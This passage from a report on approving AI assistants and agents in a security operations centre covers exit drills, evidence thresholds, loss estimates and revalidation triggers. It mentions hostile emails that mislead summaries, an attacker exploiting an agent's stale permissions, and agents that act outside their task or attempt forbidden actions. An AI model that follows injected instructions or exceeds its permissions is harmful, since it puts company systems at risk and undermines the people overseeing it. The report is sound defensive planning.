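| Cost | Another contract and approval, plus a small bill for regular tests | Suitable computers, and staff who can run the model | Extra analyst hours whenever the assistant is off |
| Readiness | Minutes if engineers have adapted and tested the instructions, otherwise weeks | Minutes if it is running, hours or days if staff must find computers first | Immediate, if the analysts still have the skills |
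| New risks | A second company receives the tickets, and it may share a cloud provider with the first | The customer must secure the model, which may be easier to trick | Slower work, tired analysts and a growing backlog |
| Best suited to | Busy services that need a model of similar quality | Very sensitive data, and investigations that hosted models may refuse | Short interruptions and small queues |

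Doing the work manually may take less extra labor than expected. Suppose each of 400 daily tickets takes an analyst two minutes longer without a summary. That adds about 13 hours of work a day, enough to occupy nearly two more analysts. The existing team could cover one day by working overtime and postponing less urgent tickets. Over 19 days, the extra work would exceed 250 hours, and the company would probably wish it had another model ready.

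For an assistant that only writes summaries, a standby vendor is one of several reasonable options. A cheaper one is to keep an older model from the same vendor tested as a fallback, and to do the work manually if all of that vendor's models become unavailable. The older model would have covered the Fable 5 suspension. A second vendor is much easier to justify for an agent that a company depends on all day.

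The manual option gets weaker the longer the company goes without using it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall, and ranking tickets is a different skill. The result is still a good reason to have analysts rank some tickets unaided every month. New analysts need this practice most, because they may never have worked without the assistant.

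### An exit drill

A company can test its plan by switching the assistant off on an ordinary working day. Two common measures for setting targets are recovery time, which is how long the company takes to restore a service, and recovery point, which is how much recent data it can tolerate losing. PocketOS's own usable backup gave it a recovery point of three months, which a test restore would have revealed.

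The targets below are examples for the ticket agent. A company should set its own before the drill, based on how long it could tolerate each failure.

| Step | Target | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent without warning the engineers | No action more than five minutes after the order | Logs from the systems it can change |
| Reverse 50 test changes, five of which an analyst has since edited | 45 reversed within an hour, and the five edits left alone | A copy saved before the test |
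| Restore a deleted practice queue | Working within four hours, with at most the last hour's tickets missing | The ticket count and the newest ticket |
| Return to the previous model version | Running within an hour, and passing the approval tests that day | The saved test results |
| Block the vendor for a full day | Analysts open 95% of urgent tickets within 15 minutes | Times recorded in the ticket system |
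| Rebuild the assistant on the fallback model | Finished within two working days, without using anything stored at the vendor | A list of whatever was missing |

During the drill, staff should delete only the practice queue, and a supervisor should be ready to restore the assistant if a real attack begins. The engineer who built the assistant should not take part, because they may be on holiday when the company needs the plan.

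The company should repeat the affected steps whenever it changes the model, the agent's permissions or the backup system. If it misses a target, it can fix the procedure or reduce the agent's permissions. For example, the agent shouldn't have permission to delete a queue until staff can restore a deleted one within four hours.

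## How much evidence should each level of access require?

A CISO needs more evidence for configurations that give a model more authority, so it helps to sort requests by authority before collecting evidence. For example, a company that can't yet restore a deleted queue can still approve an assistant that only writes summaries.

### A ladder of authority

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association behind STAR for AI, has proposed a provisional scale that runs from D0, where a model only gives advice, to D5, where it operates autonomously. Its main rule is that controls should increase with a system's authority and with the consequences of an error. An assistant that drafts replies for an employee to send needs fewer controls than one that sends them itself. An assistant that sends replies about delivery times needs fewer controls than one that sends payment instructions.

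The Alliance also separates usefulness from risk. Business owners tend to combine the two, arguing that an agent is safe enough because it would save two analysts' work. But that saving doesn't make the agent less likely to lock the wrong account. If a committee adds both into one score, a useful enough agent can pass with almost any risk. If it scores them separately, someone has to state how large the risk is before anyone decides whether the saving justifies it.

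The ladder is an untested practitioner guide, not a standard, so a CISO can borrow its reasoning but can't cite it as proof that an approval was sound. It also measures something different from the AI Assurance Levels, which rate confidence in an audit of the developer.

A ladder based on what a system can do may also understate the risk from the data it reads. The ticket summariser belongs at D0, yet it may send network diagrams and employees' personal details to the vendor. An agent that disconnects infected computers has far more power but might need only computer names and alert codes. At every level of authority, the evidence required about data protection and the vendor's own security should therefore depend mostly on how sensitive the data is.

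### What governments advise

The closest official equivalent is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. ASD wrote it with agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May.

The agencies tell organisations to classify each of an agent's actions by its potential impact, likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it, then choose safeguards to match. They don't use numbered levels. An organisation should widen an agent's access and independence in stages, and narrow them after failures. A person should approve any high-impact action in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact.

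Classifying actions works better than classifying whole systems when one command can have very different consequences. An agent would use the same command to disconnect a salesperson's laptop as to disconnect the server that dispatches a warehouse's lorries. A single level for the agent would be too strict for the laptop or too lax for the server.

A ladder of access that ends in autonomous operation goes further than the agencies' May guidance, which says that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But the guidance also explains how to approve high-stakes actions, by having several agents agree and then asking a person. In July, ASD (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence, beginning with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. After an incident with an agent in August, ASD (2026) repeated the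 stricter advice for individuals. The most sensible reading is that organisations should start with low-risk work. Because the May guidance says "only", a CISO who goes further should still write down why.

America's standards institute, NIST, has similarly proposed separate sets of security controls for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. These categories are easy to apply but are a poor guide to how much authority an agent has, since one agent with an administrator's password is more dangerous than five that summarise documents. In October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities, which organisations are meant to apply based on the risk of each transaction. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

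### The minimum evidence

The six agencies recommend many kinds of tests but set no pass marks. The table below suggests some minimums, and each column adds to the one before it. Entries marked "ASD" come from the agencies' guidance, although the agencies don't assign them to levels. The other entries are this report's synthesis of the evidence on certificates, testing, contracts and monitoring, and no standards body has endorsed it.

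| Claim | Writes text that a person checks | Acts after a person approves | Acts alone within fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor protects our data | Signed terms on training, storage and deletion, with zero data retention for the most sensitive material | The same terms for every source the agent can read | A check that each feature the agent uses is covered by those terms |
| The vendor itself is secure | A recent SOC 2 Type II report, including its exceptions, and the vendor's record of breaches | A promise of prompt notice if an intruder could have altered the model's answers | The same promise for incidents caused by the vendor's own models |
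| The model stays within scope | Scores on a few hundred old cases, compared with staff scores on the same cases | Sandbox tests before live use (ASD), including impossible tasks, and the approvers' measured catch rate | About 3,000 clean trials if one error in 1,000 is tolerable, then a staged release (ASD) |
| It withstands hostile input | The success rate of at least 30 distinct attack techniques on the exact configuration | Attacks by skilled testers (ASD), scored by what the agent did | Tests showing that fixed checks outside the model stop attacks that fool it |
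| It stays available and unchanged | A pinned version and a manual fallback | Scheduled tests of about 200 cases | A tested return to a known-good version (ASD), and a completed exit drill |

Evidence about a hosted vendor's security matters more as the customer gives its agent more authority, because an intruder who could alter the model's answers could also direct the agent.

Strong evidence in one row doesn't make up for missing evidence in another, so a company with a gap should fill it or give the model less authority.

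The table has no column for an agent that acts alone where a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse, because the agencies' rule on prior approval excludes it.

### First request: a read-only summariser

Suppose the company is a retailer with 30,000 computers and several automated warehouses. Its head of security operations asks for the simplest form of the ticket assistant, which would receive each ticket, return a five-line summary and have no access to any other system. The analysts would still open every ticket.

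The company starts with the data, which carries most of this request's risk. It obtains zero data retention and adds a program that removes passwords from tickets before they leave the company. It then tests the assistant on 100 past intrusions and 300 ordinary tickets. The assistant's summaries leave out something important in four of the intrusions, compared with six for the analysts' original notes. The company also tests 300 hostile emails built from 40 techniques, and four of the emails produce a misleading summary.

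The CISO can approve this request despite the four successes. An analyst reads the email as well as the summary, so the likely harm is a few wasted minutes. The approval holds only while the analysts keep opening the tickets. Four successes would be alarming for an agent that could lock accounts.

### Second request: an agent that isolates computers

Isolating a computer means cutting it off from the network so that an intruder can't use it to reach others. The same manager wants an agent that does this without waiting for an analyst. The company expects about 20,000 isolations a year, or 55 a day. Most will be brief, lasting only while a scanner checks the machine.

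The company can estimate the yearly cost of the agent's mistakes as follows:

L = N·p·[r·c1 + (1−r)·c2]

L is the expected yearly loss, N is the number of actions, and p is the share of actions that are errors. Staff reverse a share r of the errors in time, which the company defines as within 15 minutes. Each reversed error costs c1, and each of the others costs c2.

With 20,000 isolations a year and an error rate of 0.1%, the agent wrongly isolates 20 computers a year. Suppose an error costs $500 if staff reverse it in time and $50,000 if they don't. If staff reverse half of the errors in time, the company loses 10 × $500 plus 10 × $50,000, or $505,000. If they reverse 95% in time, it loses 19 × $500 plus $50,000, or $59,500.

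| Error rate | Half reversed in time | 95% reversed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $505,000 | $59,500 |
| 1% | $5,050,000 | $595,000 |

Getting better at reversing mistaken actions cuts the loss by a factor of about 8.5 without changing the model. To get the same benefit from a better model, the company would need one with an error rate of about 0.012%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take roughly 25,000 error-free trials. A few drills and a button that reconnects a computer would cost much less.

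The 95% figure also needs evidence. If staff wrongly isolate 20 practice computers and their colleagues restore 19 in time, the true share could still be as low as about 75%, which would make the expected loss $257,500. The company should also run some of these drills at night, when the fewest people are available to notice.

The formula gives only the cost of errors. The company still has to compare that cost with the damage that faster isolation would prevent and with the cost of the errors analysts make now. Estimating these amounts separately follows the Alliance's advice and lets the business owner argue that stopping intruders sooner is worth a $59,500 loss.

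### When one error could be ruinous

Two agents can have the same expected loss even if one is much more dangerous. Suppose the first costs the retailer about $59,500 every year in small mistakes. The second usually costs nothing, but about once in 336 years it shuts down every warehouse during the busiest week and costs $20 million, which also averages about $59,500 a year. If the retailer can survive a loss of at most $10 million, it can absorb the first agent's losses indefinitely, but the second agent could bankrupt it in any year.

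Testing wouldn't help much with the second agent. It takes 20,000 actions a year and makes its disastrous error about once in 6.7 million actions, so the company would need around 20 million trials without that error to show that the rate was no higher. The company can prevent the error far more easily by not connecting the agent to the warehouse systems.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen at the same time. If the 20 wrong isolations came one at a time, staff might reverse 19 of them. But a faulty update or a wave of hostile emails could cause all 20 in the same hour. If staff reversed only ten in time, the company would lose $505,000, even though the error rate for the year was as predicted.

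A limit of ten isolations an hour would contain this, but it would also slow the agent during a real outbreak, when the company might want to isolate hundreds of computers at once. The company could have the agent send an analyst a list to approve all at once when it reaches the limit. That would take a few minutes longer than full autonomy, and in a fast attack the company could lose more computers in those minutes. The CISO should explain that risk openly to the business owner.

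### The decision record

The CISO should record each decision on about one page, so that whoever inherits it can see what the company approved and why. The entries below are invented.

| Entry | Ticket summariser | Isolation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Pinned model version, instructions version 6, tickets with passwords removed, text output only | Same model version, instructions version 3, office laptops only, at most ten isolations an hour |
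| Decision | Approved until 30 June 2027 | Approved until 1 March 2027 to propose isolations, with an analyst approving each one |
| Evidence and date | SOC 2 report for the year to 30 September 2026; old tickets tested 2 December; hostile emails tested 4 December | The same SOC 2 report; 300 clean sandbox trials on 9 December; 19 of 20 practice errors reversed on 11 December |
| Gaps | The SOC 2 report leaves out one subprocessor | The true error rate could be about 1%; no outside specialist has attacked the agent; no night drill |
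| Owner of the residual risk | Head of security operations | Chief operating officer |
| Conditions for refusal | The vendor won't rule out training on tickets, or analysts will stop opening them | The agent can reach a warehouse system, or staff reverse fewer than 18 of 20 practice errors |
| Triggers for revalidation | A new model version, new instructions or a new source of tickets | The same, plus any new permission, any wrong isolation and any change to the reconnect procedure |

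The chief operating officer owns the second risk because a wrong isolation stops other departments' work, and the security team shouldn't accept that risk for them. The owner has to be a named person with the power to switch the agent off, so a real record would include a name beside the job title.

The gaps are the most useful entry and the one people are most tempted to leave blank. If the entry says "The true error rate could be about 1%," the chief operating officer can see that the yearly loss might be $595,000 even with good reversal. That risk would be missing if the same 300 trials were summarized as "Testing completed successfully."

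The company should set the conditions for refusal in advance, as it does the pass marks for its tests.

### What should reopen a decision

An expiry date catches only slow changes. The company also needs a list of events that require it to repeat some of its tests, and a rule for what the agent may do in the meantime.

| Trigger | What to repeat | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or a known change to the vendor's filters | The tests of scope and hostile input | Keep the old version if the vendor still offers it |
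| New instructions | The old tickets and hostile emails | Keep the old instructions |
| A new tool, permission or data source | The sandbox tests, at the level the agent would then reach | Run without the addition |
| Two alarms in a row from scheduled tests | A search for the cause, then the failed tests | Have a person approve every action |
| An action outside the task, or a narrow escape | A check of every limit on the agent | Stop the agent |
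| A security incident at the vendor | The evidence on data and vendor security | Stop sending sensitive material until the vendor explains |
| People using the output differently | The test of analysts and assistant together | Return to the approved practice |

New tools are the easiest trigger to miss. ASD and its partners describe an imagined company whose agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker breaks into that component. Because the agent relies on permissions it checked earlier, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. This could happen even if the original approval of the ticket agent was sound.

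The agencies also recommend automatic rules that cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. These rules work faster than a committee, and the company can restore the permissions after a false alarm.

American agencies have published more detailed advice on agents that leave their task. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with CISA and the National Security Agency, recommends verifying and strengthening containment before resuming the agent's activity. ("Super intelligence" is the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

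According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A company should treat near-misses as triggers, because an agent that tried a forbidden action and failed may succeed after the next model update. The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed the agent. That distinction helps investigators find the cause, but the retailer should stop its agent either way.

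### Is this too slow for business?

A manager who wants the isolation agent could fairly object to weeks of tests when attackers can exploit a known flaw within hours. Slow approval also pushes employees towards personal accounts. The complaint would be justified if the summariser had to pass every test in the third column of the evidence table.

Most requests need much less evidence. The company checks a vendor's certificates, contract and breach record once, then reuses that evidence for every request involving the vendor until it expires. A second summariser on the same model for a different team might need only a new risk owner and a few days of tests on that team's documents.

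The isolation agent can also be useful before it has passed every test. While it only proposes isolations, analysts can approve them with one click, which is probably faster than finding and isolating each computer themselves. At 55 proposals a day, the company collects 3,000 real cases in about 55 days. Those cases count as evidence only if someone determines whether each isolation was right, because an analyst who approves every proposal without checking it would make the agent's record look clean even if it made mistakes.

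The company can also estimate the cost of waiting. Suppose full autonomy would prevent $1 million more damage a year than one-click approval does. A two-month delay would cost about $167,000. After 300 trials without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. If staff reversed half the errors in time, errors could cost about $842,000 over the same two months, so the company should wait. If staff reversed 95%, errors would cost at most about $99,000, so starting early would be better, provided the agent can't reach the warehouses.

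ASD's guidance would probably still tell the company to wait, because it asks organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. That is good advice for companies that haven't measured how quickly they can reverse an error. For a company that has, two more months of testing may be less safe than a limited launch, because the delay also helps intruders. The manager who wants the agent sooner can help most by paying for the night drills and the reconnect button.
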